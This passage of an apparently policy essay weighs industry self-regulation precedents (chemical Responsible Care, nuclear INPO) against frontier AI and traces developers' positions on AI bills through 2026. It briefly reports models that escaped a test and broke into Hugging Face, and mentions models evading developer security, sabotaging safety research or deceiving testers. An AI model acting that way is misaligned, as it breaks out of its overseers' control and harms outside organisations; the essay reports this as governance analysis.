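The same two economists found the opposite for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimates that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a 69 percent reduction. A second method gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. King and Lenox's finding on pollution therefore does not carry over to safety. A likely reason is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its own workers, whereas routine emissions mostly harm the neighbours. Companies that share what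 they know will make the most progress on problems they already want to solve. By the same reasoning, AI developers should need little pressure to stop a model from deleting a customer's files, and much more to guard against dangers to people who are not their customers.

From 2005 the association required outside certification, and it still requires third-party audits, according to the American Chemistry Council. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared plants before and after the change and found no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found none on accidents either. One explanation is that an auditor can only hold a company to the standard the company has accepted, and a company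 can have every procedure in the code in place without polluting less. The White House Accord has the same weakness because it leaves its controls undefined.

### Why nuclear operators listened to their inspectors

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), based on well over one hundred interviews, is the classic account of what followed.

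Self-regulation worked here because each operator's future depended on the others' safety. Before the accident, officials told Rees, each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself". Afterwards the operators understood that another meltdown at the worst-run plant could destroy the industry, however well they ran their own plants. They also shared a financial risk. The Price-Anderson Act, which limits what a nuclear operator has to pay after an accident, makes the owners of other reactors contribute if the damage is large enough. The blogger Jack Devanney calls this a "suicide pact" and credits it with the industry's quick response.

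Chemical companies shared a reputation too, so mutual exposure cannot be the whole explanation. INPO could also find out what its members were doing and had several ways to make them change. *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), a chapter of the US national commission's report on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, describes the system as it stood about thirty years after Three Mile Island. INPO inspected all 66 American nuclear sites every two years. Each team had about 20 members. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for up to two years, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. They spent two weeks studying plant data, two weeks on site and one or two more writing the report. INPO discouraged box-ticking and did not write its reports as checklists.

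INPO then graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president met privately with the chief executives of all 26 utilities and told them every grade. An executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain why at the meeting. A 5 meant a shutdown, and INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. The other executives had good reason to press a utility with poor grades to improve, and they sometimes lent it staff.

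Bad grades also cost money. The plants' owners insured themselves through a mutual company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which could see the grades and charged less for well-run plants. No utility ever left INPO, but one that did would have had to show the insurer that it had arranged equivalent oversight, and would probably have lost its cover.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency that could close a plant, backed up INPO. Starting in December 1984, for example, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including employees asleep on the job. The owner, Philadelphia Electric, did too little, and INPO's concerns prompted the NRC to shut the plant down. A panel convened by INPO then condemned the company's plan to reopen it, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

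American nuclear plants became safer over INPO's first three decades. They had far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns, and the commission reports that collective radiation accident rates fell by a factor of six from their level in the 1980s. It is hard to say how much of this improvement was due to INPO, because every utility joined, leaving no non-members for comparison. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that this problem is common in concentrated industries. The evidence for INPO therefore comes from interviews, trends and episodes such as Peach Bottom, and is weaker than the statistical evidence against Responsible Care on pollution. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has criticized some of INPO's inspections as too lenient and questioned whether an inspector paid by the industry can be impartial.

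The public could not settle that question, because INPO kept its grades secret. James Ellis, then its president, said confidentiality was one of the reasons the system worked. Secrecy probably encouraged plant managers to be frank, but outsiders had to trust INPO to alert the NRC when necessary.

### When a promise takes the place of a law

A voluntary programme can do some good and still leave the public worse off if it prevents a law that would have done more. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) explains how. Campaigning for a law takes time and money, so companies that want to avoid the law can offer voluntary measures just good enough to make a campaign not worth organising.

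Suppose a law would be worth 100 to the public and would cost 30 to campaign for, a net gain of 70. If the companies voluntarily adopt measures worth 71, the law would add only 29, so nobody would spend 30 campaigning for it. The public gains 71 instead of 70, and the companies avoid a law that would have required more of them. Both sides are better off as long as the companies keep their promises.

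But if the companies keep only half of their promises, the public has 35.5. Even a shortfall of 2 percent would leave it with 69.6, slightly less than it would have gained by campaigning for the law. People who noticed that the promises were half kept would start campaigning, because the law would then add 64.5. The companies can therefore benefit from breaking a promise only while nobody can tell that they have broken it. Outsiders often could not tell whether a company had broken one of the 2023 White House commitments or had kept it without saying so.

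The quality of the promise depends on how easily the public could get the law. The same arithmetic with other campaign costs gives these results:

| Cost of campaigning | Public's net gain from the law | Smallest whole-number promise that prevents a campaign | What the public has if the promise is half kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 91 | 45.5 |
| 30 | 70 | 71 | 35.5 |
| 80 | 20 | 21 | 10.5 |

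Companies can head off a law with a weak promise if campaigning for it is expensive, but they have to offer nearly as much as the law would if campaigning is cheap. Maxwell and colleagues found support for this in data on toxic chemicals. They used growth in the membership of conservation groups as a sign that regulation was becoming more likely, and found that a greater threat led firms to release less.

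Self-regulation of coal ash went badly. American electric utilities had opposed federal and state rules on the toxic ash from their power stations, and they adopted a voluntary "Action Plan" through an industry group. The EPA stepped back from regulating. In 2008 an earthen dam in eastern Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of coal ash, according to the oil spill commission.

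In the model, companies make promises to avoid a law, but a promise can prevent a law whatever the motive. The White House Accord could prevent legislation even if every signer wanted it.

### How frontier AI compares

Self-regulation seems to need a small number of companies, conduct that outsiders can observe, penalties for cheating and a credible threat of legislation. Andrew King gives a similar list in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business), and adds that successful programmes have a forum where members can revise the rules.

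The condition that frontier AI meets best is having few companies. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, estimates that a regulatory body could have perhaps a dozen members, fewer than half the number of nuclear utilities. But AI developers compete much harder. King and Lenox, drawing on Rees, note that government regulation limited competition between nuclear operators, so an operator lost little competitive advantage by helping another run its reactor safely. An AI developer that let a rival's engineers inspect its training methods might lose its lead. The head of the US offshore drilling regulator had a similar concern about trade secrets when the oil spill commission considered an oil industry version of INPO, the nuclear industry's self-regulatory body.

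It is also less clear that one AI company's accident would hurt the others. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that it would, because a rare and widely publicised disaster would damage the whole industry's reputation, as Three Mile Island did for nuclear power. The lawsuits of 2026 are mixed evidence. Four nonprofits sued five companies together, but Florida's attorney general sued only OpenAI. A smaller accident might help a competitor that markets itself as the safe choice. The shared risk will discipline the industry most if companies expect the public to blame all of them for one company's accident.

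Observable conduct is a harder condition for AI developers to meet. King and Lenox could study chemical plants because the law made every large one report its emissions, and they warned that such a study would be almost impossible in many industries. AI has no agreed equivalent of pounds of toxic emissions or emergency shutdowns per year. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) found that companies' reports about themselves were the only check on their voluntary commitments. METR's embedded evaluators have since begun to provide an outside check at Anthropic and OpenAI, and unlike INPO's inspectors, they can publish their findings. But no organisation inspects all the frontier developers against one standard, as INPO did with its 66 sites.

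The AI industry also has no penalties of its own. Thomas notes that every major developer except Musk's company belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, but the forum cannot make a company join or punish one that breaks its rules. Antitrust law restricts the penalties competitors can agree to impose on each other, which was also a problem for Responsible Care.

Insurance is unlikely to fill the gap soon. According to Fortune (2026), insurers have no trusted outside assessment of catastrophic AI risk on which to base premiums. INPO's grades served that purpose for the nuclear insurer. Even with good information, private insurers can offer only limited cover. According to Thomas, the whole pool of private nuclear insurers offers policies of just $500 million, while a single airliner carries cover of $750 million to $2 billion. Insurers could still charge more for carelessness that leads to ordinary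 losses, such as a break-in by an AI agent, and this might improve habits that also matter in a catastrophe.

Thomas proposes adding the missing penalties by law. In his plan, Congress would require frontier developers to join the Frontier Model Forum, which would write binding rules under a new federal agency. The plan follows the example of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which writes rules for more than 3,000 American brokerage firms and can fine them or ban them from the business. The federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has to approve its major rules. Minor changes take effect at once, but the SEC can reverse them within 60 days. Under such a system, a model that scored above a set threshold on a test of biological risk would have to pass further tests before release. If the company released it anyway, the forum could suspend the model and fine the company.

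In 2004 the SEC let the largest investment banks join a voluntary programme in which they assessed their own risks. The SEC ended the programme in 2008, after banks such as Bear Stearns had badly misjudged their exposure to the housing market, and the SEC's chairman called the design "fundamentally flawed". This supports Thomas's emphasis on compulsory membership and a supervisor with its own powers. Lawfare reports that the US executive branch is considering a body of this kind for AI.

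Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) are more hopeful about voluntary initiatives in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*. They studied aviation and nuclear power and conclude that such initiatives can put companies' expertise and resources to good use against new risks. That is plausible for AI, where developers know far more than any agency. But both industries have strong regulators, so they are better evidence of what voluntary initiatives can add to regulation than of what they can do without it.

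The threat of law has become more credible during 2026. As late as April, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* stated that no institution could make a developer change, delay or withdraw a model. By mid-July the US government had intervened twice in five weeks to restrict or delay access to frontier models, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), and the European Commission's enforcement powers took effect in August.

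These interventions are a poor substitute for the NRC, however. Nuclear operators knew what the NRC required, so they could organise their inspections around it. AI developers cannot do the same, because the White House reportedly keeps its standards secret. Companies may also fear a sudden order about one model without expecting a general law, which gives them more reason to stay on good terms with the White House than to build a strict inspectorate.

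A developer that wants a general law can make it more likely by paying part of the cost of the campaign. In the example, voluntary measures worth 71 prevented a campaign because it would have cost the public 30 to win a law that added only 29. If one company contributed 10, the public would spend only 20 to gain 29, and the campaign would go ahead.

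## What laws have AI developers asked for, and which have they opposed?

In September 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, asked a closed meeting of technology executives whether the government needed to regulate AI, and every executive raised a hand. *The not-so-subtle self-interest behind tech warnings not to 'stifle innovation'* (Lazzaro, 2023) describes industry figures warning within a week that regulation would hold back innovation and help China. Most of those quoted were investors or heads of smaller companies, so their warnings don't show that the executives at the meeting were insincere. The developers' own letters, lobbying and campaign money are better evidence.

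| Measure | Developers for it | Developers against it, or trying to weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, 2022–23 | – | OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, Aleph Alpha |
| California's SB 1047, 2024 | Anthropic, cautiously and after amendments; Musk | OpenAI, Google, Meta |
| Ten-year ban on state AI laws, 2025 | Google, Meta and Microsoft, according to the *Financial Times* | Anthropic |
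| California's SB 53, 2025 | Anthropic | OpenAI, Meta |
| New York's RAISE Act, 2025 | Anthropic, after early objections; OpenAI, once it was law | – |
| Massachusetts bill on outside evaluators, 2026 | Anthropic, apparently | Google and OpenAI, apparently |

### Europe's AI Act

OpenAI was lobbying to narrow the AI Act before it released ChatGPT. In September 2022 it sent European officials a paper arguing against treating general-purpose models as high-risk by default, which *Time* published the following June. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," the company wrote of its main model at the time, though customers could put it to high-risk uses. Google and Microsoft also wanted the heaviest duties to fall on companies that used a model for something risky, such as screening job applicants. That approach works badly for dangers that come from the model itself, which the customer can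 neither see nor fix, though it is reasonable for ordinary software.

On 24 May 2023, eight days after asking the US Senate for a licensing agency, Altman said OpenAI would try to comply with the European law but would "cease operating" in the EU if it could not. Two days later he said the company had no plans to leave.

European developers fought binding rules harder. France's Mistral, whose advisers included the former French digital minister Cédric O, and Germany's Aleph Alpha lobbied their governments for lighter rules. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding rules for the largest models with "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", at first without penalties. EU negotiators kept binding duties in the deal they reached that December.

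In July 2025 the EU published a voluntary code that developers can follow to show they comply with its AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it. Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

### California's SB 1047

The first serious test in the United States was SB 1047, a California bill from State Senator Scott Wiener. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write and follow a safety plan and be able to shut a model down. The state's attorney general could have sued developers if they failed to take reasonable care and a catastrophe followed.

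OpenAI opposed the bill. In a letter to Wiener on 21 August 2024, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that Congress should deal with such risks instead. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had endorsed three Senate bills, but they mainly concerned research, education and a federal institute that would develop voluntary standards, and none would have required the company to make a model safer. Two former employees, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, pointed out that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation, and wrote that "when actual regulation is on the table, he opposes it".

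Google and Meta also sent letters against the bill. Meta argued that developers would stop releasing models for anyone to download and modify if they could be held liable for what other people did with them. Musk supported the bill even though he had his own model to protect. More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies also supported it, some of whom worked for firms lobbying against it.

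In July, Anthropic said it would support the bill only if legislators amended it. It asked them to narrow the state's power to act before any harm had occurred and to drop a proposed new regulator. Wiener accepted many of the changes. On 21 August, Amodei wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but added that Anthropic was not certain of this. Anthropic had helped to weaken the bill and then gave it lukewarm support, though no other large developer except Musk's offered as much. Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

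### The transparency laws of 2025

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, asked for much less, mainly transparency. Anthropic endorsed it on 8 September 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it.

OpenAI and Meta lobbied against SB 53. In an open letter to Newsom in August 2025, OpenAI asked California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. This would spare companies some duplicated paperwork, but it would also let them satisfy a binding state law by joining a voluntary arrangement. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, which had campaigned for SB 53, later disclosed that OpenAI had subpoenaed his private messages about the bill while legislators were still debating it. OpenAI said it was investigating whether Musk, with whom it was in litigation, was funding its critics. That might explain a question about Encode's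 donors, but it hardly explains a demand for messages about a state bill.

A year later OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It was the first major developer to ask for changes to the law, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. On 21 August 2026, a few weeks after two of its models had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, the company proposed extending the law to models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for serious incidents, which OpenAI defined as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted better protection against models that circumvent a developer's internal security.

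The request was sensible, since the break-in had not triggered any duty under the existing law. But it was also narrow, because OpenAI asked for a rule against the kind of accident it had just had. Its definition would leave out, for example, a model that quietly sabotaged its developer's own safety research.

Anthropic was slower to support New York's RAISE Act than its later account suggests. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei lists the act among the laws Anthropic helped pass, along with California's SB 53 and a similar Illinois bill, SB 315. But when the New York legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, Anthropic took no official position, and its co-founder Jack Clark complained that the act was too broad and that its fines could hurt smaller companies. Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed the act after Governor Hochul signed a version closer to SB 53.

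### Who wanted to block the states

Developers that oppose state laws usually argue that Congress should write one rule for the whole country. In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House for relief from hundreds of pending state bills in return for a voluntary partnership with the federal government. Google also asked for federal preemption.

Two months later the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, without replacing them with federal safety rules. The *Financial Times* reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were urging the Senate to agree to the ban. Amodei opposed it in the *New York Times*, calling it "far too blunt", and asked for a federal transparency standard instead. The Senate removed the ban from the bill on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Another attempt to pass a ban, through the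 annual defence bill, failed in December.

Altman had meanwhile moved away from licensing. In 2023 he had proposed an agency that could grant and revoke licences, which would have required companies to get government approval before releasing powerful AI. At a Senate hearing in May 2025 he said that such a requirement would be "disastrous" for America's lead.

A company can sincerely prefer federal law, because fifty different sets of rules would be a nuisance and models are used across state lines. Its motives are easier to judge from what it will accept while it waits for Congress. A company that wanted strong national rules could have let the states act first and asked Congress to override them later. The companies that backed the ten-year ban on state AI laws wanted Congress to override the states first, with no guarantee that national rules would follow.

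In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft would set up a federal framework and preempt state laws on the development of AI models for three years, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). In July they also introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require outside evaluation of models for catastrophic risk.

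### The election money

Much of the argument over preemption moved into the 2026 congressional elections through super PACs, which are committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates.

Leading the Future started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments and reported raising $125 million that year. Its main backers were the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, who together gave at least $25 million. OpenAI said it had given nothing itself. The group wanted a single national framework and opposed state regulation. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress.

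Meta put about $65 million into separate super PACs to elect state politicians friendly to the AI industry. By comparison, OpenAI spent $1.76 million on federal lobbying in all of 2024.

On the other side, two former congressmen, the Republican Chris Stewart and the Democrat Brad Carson, founded Public First to support candidates who favoured AI safeguards. They hoped to raise $50 million. Anthropic gave the group's political arm $20 million in February 2026, about a sixth of what Leading the Future had raised the year before. Anthropic said it wanted transparency rules, controls on chip exports and no preemption of state laws unless Congress passed something stronger. The gift is good evidence that Anthropic wanted some kind of regulation, because it was expensive and set the company against investors and officials who could cause it trouble.

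Leading the Future's side did badly in competitive races in November. Molly White's *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026) counts cryptocurrency and AI super PACs together because both industries were trying to choose their future regulators. By the morning after the election, the side they backed had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called. The groups had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side. Their overall record looked much better because most of the races they entered were in safe seats, and White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* notes that they won all of those.

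Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost, though her figures do not show how much of the lost money came from the AI industry alone. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts". The newsletter *Transformer* also judged that groups favouring AI safety had done well.

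Public First's verdict may overstate how much AI policy affected the results. Democrats won both houses of Congress, so a group that had spent heavily on Republicans in close races was bound to lose many of them. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) finds that opposition to data centres helped decide some important races, but that is a different complaint from fear of catastrophe. Still, the results show legislators that they can survive an expensive campaign by the AI industry, which makes the next threat of one less frightening.

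### From transparency to testing

In June 2026 Amodei argued that transparency laws were no longer enough. He said he had preferred them earlier because few politicians would have accepted anything stricter, and because nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, so detailed rules might have created pointless work while missing the real dangers. He concluded that the risks had become definite enough to legislate against after Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, proved remarkably good at finding security flaws.

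His model was the Federal Aviation Administration, which has to certify an aircraft design before airlines can fly it. The proposal had five parts:

- A qualified third party would test every model above a set level of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse.
- The government could block or deter the deployment of a model that posed unacceptable risks in those areas, with protections against political favouritism.
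- The testers would be either a government agency or private organisations that the government authorised and inspected.
- Developers would have to protect their model weights and regularly hire people to attack their defences.
- Developers would have to report safety incidents in the four areas promptly.

Amodei presents this as a step beyond what was possible in 2023 and 2024, but he had asked for something very similar in July 2023. He told a Senate subcommittee then that new models should have to pass rigorous safety tests before release, and he also compared them to cars and aeroplanes. Anthropic's support for transparency laws was thus a retreat from his earlier position, and he had returned to that position by 2026. He also said that the most powerful systems might soon resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, in which case he would want stricter rules.

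### The bill that Anthropic circulated

On 16 October 2026, *Politico* published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had given to a few congressional offices.

Anthropic's leaked draft bill would have let the government block AI models, but the power would have been hard to use. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, explains that a model could be blocked only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent and involved more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. The Commerce Department would then have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.

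Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, finds Anthropic's draft bill weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Both would require outside evaluators and preempt state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53 and the RAISE Act. But Anthropic's draft set no standards for evaluators, who could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal think tank, expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Under Anthropic's draft, a court would decide every question without deferring to the Commerce Department or the evaluators. The court would have to weigh the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public, but Calvin noted that the draft did not require it to weigh the harm of not blocking the model.

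The draft would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thought it would probably be harder to get a court order against a dangerous model under the draft than under existing law. Since the Commerce Department could never set standards for what counted as a safe model, only a new act of Congress could have tightened the rules.

Hashim does think the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, escaped models, and automated AI research. Wanting a judge involved is also understandable, since the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year and the administration had shown in June that it could take leading models offline. Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, concluded that Anthropic feared enforcement against itself more than it feared a government too weak to enforce rules on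 everyone.

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft put the company's existing proposals into legal language because policymakers had asked for that. He said it left out some things Anthropic wanted, and that the ideas on pacing were too new to include. He conceded that the wording on preemption was "not precise enough" and said Anthropic would revise it. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that nobody puts their ideal law into a draft for Congress, but thinks that starting from such a weak text was a very bad sign.

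Cimino's explanation does not account for why the draft left out one of the main safeguards in Anthropic's own proposal. In June Amodei had asked for the government to authorise and inspect evaluators, but the draft let them certify themselves. On 7 December, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026), Amodei said that he had not read the text, that the team had gone beyond its task, and that the company had made mistakes. That may well be true, but it also means that on the most important law Anthropic had tried to influence, Congress was reading something different from what Amodei was telling the public.

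### Amodei's five principles

Amodei's November essay asks for much more than the leaked draft did. Lifland quotes most of the proposed principles:

1. **Risk assessments.** Developers would assess the risks each time they began to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test frontier models. The government could block a release, and could also block training or internal use, through a defined administrative process.
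3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer would have to give them roughly the access an employee has.
4. **A speed limit.** For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a developer could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of later ones. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially.
5. **Pacing.** The government could stop a developer from training or deploying models beyond certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match.

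The power to block training matters most, since the October draft required proof of imminent disaster before a court would act. The principles also reverse the draft's approach to the states. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei wants federal law mainly to set minimum standards, with states free to go further in most areas, and says that complying with federal law should not protect a company from being sued for negligence.

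The fourth principle is the easiest to evaluate, because forecasters have estimated its effects. A developer that finishes a model much better at AI research than its predecessor could sell and test it during the wait, but its own researchers would have to keep working with the old one, so each new generation would start later. Lifland estimates that a 60 to 90 day wait from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock used the same group's forecasting model and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days.

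Lifland's estimates generously assume that the wait applies to every small improvement. If it applied only to "significantly greater" capabilities, a developer could release many modest upgrades and argue that none was significant. Legislators would need to define "significantly greater" or count the upgrades together.

Lifland supports the first three principles and wants a longer wait. On the fifth, he would rather limit the computing power that developers spend on research than require proof of safety before each advance, since nobody can yet reliably assess the risk of a new model. A regulator can also count chips more easily than it can determine whether a model is deceiving its testers.

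### OpenAI's proposed limits

In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman propose limits but do not offer a bill. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable, and the first would depend on whether humans could still monitor what the models were doing. They suggest perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as a common measure, as OpenAI's chief scientist had the week before. They also argue that shared rules are needed to keep cautious companies from falling behind, and say that OpenAI's pause in September came "at a real competitive cost".

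As Constantin points out, they do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers obeyed it, or what would happen to a developer that did not. Those are the main things a law has to settle. They write that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than lose control of it. This is a stronger statement than any of Amodei's principles, but it contains nothing a regulator could enforce.

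Brockman's signature is hard to reconcile with his donations a year earlier, which made him one of the largest donors to a campaign against state AI regulation. He could say that he has always wanted national rules, or that the events of 2026 changed his mind, and either might be true. A large donation to candidates who favour binding limits would be more convincing than another statement.

### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia

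Google DeepMind's public position differs from its parent company's lobbying. Hassabis has endorsed the direction of Amodei's plan and the idea of a global pact on human control, while Google opposed SB 1047 and asked for preemption in 2025. In September 2026, The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* described a disagreement over a Massachusetts proposal to require large developers to hire independent evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks. Anthropic was already asking for compulsory outside testing, so it presumably supported the proposal. If so, Google and OpenAI opposed a requirement to use outside evaluators in the same month that their leaders welcomed Amodei's call for them.

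Microsoft has changed its position more than once. In May 2023 its president, Brad Smith, proposed licensing the most capable models and the data centres that run them. Two years later its lobbyists reportedly pressed for the ban on state laws. By December 2026 Mustafa Suleyman, who heads its AI division, wanted governments to "define the safe frontier for AI development in law" during 2027, and said industry standards were not enough on their own. A Microsoft white paper, *AI Safety Can't Wait*, recommends legal limits on the most dangerous capabilities, government evaluation of advanced models, safeguards against misuse, better incident response and international cooperation, according to Newsweek. It also calls for safeguards on AI that does AI research, with stricter ones as the research becomes more autonomous.

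Meta has opposed binding rules more consistently than any other big developer. It fought both of Wiener's bills, refused to sign the European code and spent tens of millions of dollars on state elections. In September 2026 it did sign the White House Accord, which has no means of enforcement.

Nvidia trains models too, but it earns most of its money by selling chips to others, so a general slowdown would reduce its sales whichever developer was ahead. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in December 2025 that state-by-state regulation would bring the industry to a halt. Nvidia has also lobbied against tighter controls on chip exports and rejected proposals to build tracking or shutdown mechanisms into its chips. Anthropic signed the same Accord as Nvidia, but Amodei's November essay supports three bills in Congress to restrict exports, including the Chip Security Act, which would require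 chips to report their location.

Musk supported SB 1047 and backed Amodei's call for a slowdown, but his company xAI sued California in December 2025 to overturn a law that requires developers to describe their training data.

### California's bills for 2027

Two bills introduced in California on 7 December 2026 would write into law much of what the developers say they want. Neither has had a vote. Lexie White, in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, reports that the session starts in earnest on 4 January 2027. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sponsors both bills with two advocacy groups, Encode and the Secure AI Project.

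Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1, the ASSURE Act, would strengthen SB 53. The state would assign evaluators to large developers, and developers would have to address severe risks before using a model internally as well as before releasing it. The Office of Emergency Services could order a company to stop training, using or releasing a model. According to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the bill would also count recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk and lower the computing threshold from 10²⁶ operations to 10²⁵, the level the EU uses.

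SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, from State Senator Josh Becker, would go further and slow development directly. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, describe its two main mechanisms, which would apply to developers that had spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year:

- **A research cap.** A developer could use no more than a set percentage of its computing power for frontier AI research, including training and experiments.
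- **A waiting period.** For a set time after it last changed a model, a developer could not use that model to automate frontier AI research. It could still sell the model, test it and use it for safety work.

The bill leaves both the percentage and the length of the wait blank. Becker wants both mechanisms to start on 1 April 2027. California laws normally take effect the January after they pass, so that date would require an urgency measure and a two-thirds vote in each house. From July 2027 the Office of Emergency Services could further limit the rate of progress and set a minimum share of computing power for safety. Developers would also have to publish monthly reports on how they divided their computing power.

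Lifland and colleagues think the bill might gain about a year if everything goes very well. They support it and have advised the Secure AI Project on it, but they also list its faults. The worst is that it exempts models trained with less than 10²⁵ operations. Training methods improve so quickly that a new model just under that threshold might do better research than the older, larger models that the wait would still allow, and a company could switch to the new one. A developer could also let a startup do the research with the developer's latest model and then buy the results. Independent checks on the reports would not begin until October 2028, 18 months after the cap.

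The fines would be far heavier than SB 53's. For each day of each violation, a developer would owe up to $1 million or a percentage of its worldwide revenue, whichever was greater. The bill leaves that percentage blank. Even at $1 million a day, a violation that lasted a year could cost $365 million, more than a third of the minimum that any covered developer spends on research. The richest companies might still find that worth paying, so the percentage matters a great deal.

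As drafted, the federal Great American AI Act would override state rules on model development, possibly including both bills, for three years.

Mowshowitz surveyed reactions the next day and found support among individual employees of AI developers, but he listed no company that had taken a position. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI supported both bills, and his colleague Leo Gao was very excited about them. Another OpenAI employee, who writes as Roon, liked AB 1 but worried about the cap on research in SB 27. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the bills urgent and hoped Google would support them.

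Anthropic will find it hardest to stay neutral. A week before AB 1 was introduced, Amodei asked for embedded evaluators and the power to block training, and the bill contains both. SB 27 includes the waiting period he proposed. He has also said that states should be free to go further than Congress. Anthropic could reasonably object to the research cap, which he has not proposed, or ask legislators to set the wait at the 60 to 90 days he suggested. If it opposed both bills because it preferred a federal law, it would be repeating OpenAI's argument against SB 1047.

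## Does it help or harm when developers help to write the rules?

The companies that an AI law would restrain know the most about what it should cover. They know how they trained their models, which tests went wrong and which safeguards failed. Legislators learn most of this only when a company tells them. OpenAI disclosed to both the public and the European AI Office that its models had broken into Hugging Face in July 2026, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. OpenAI then proposed a way to close the gap that the incident had exposed in California's law.

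Rules written without this knowledge can miss the danger or go out of date. When EU negotiators settled on a threshold of 10²⁵ operations in 2023, only the very largest models had used that much computing power. Leading models now use about 10²⁷, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), so the threshold now covers models trained with a hundredth of the computing power that leading models use.

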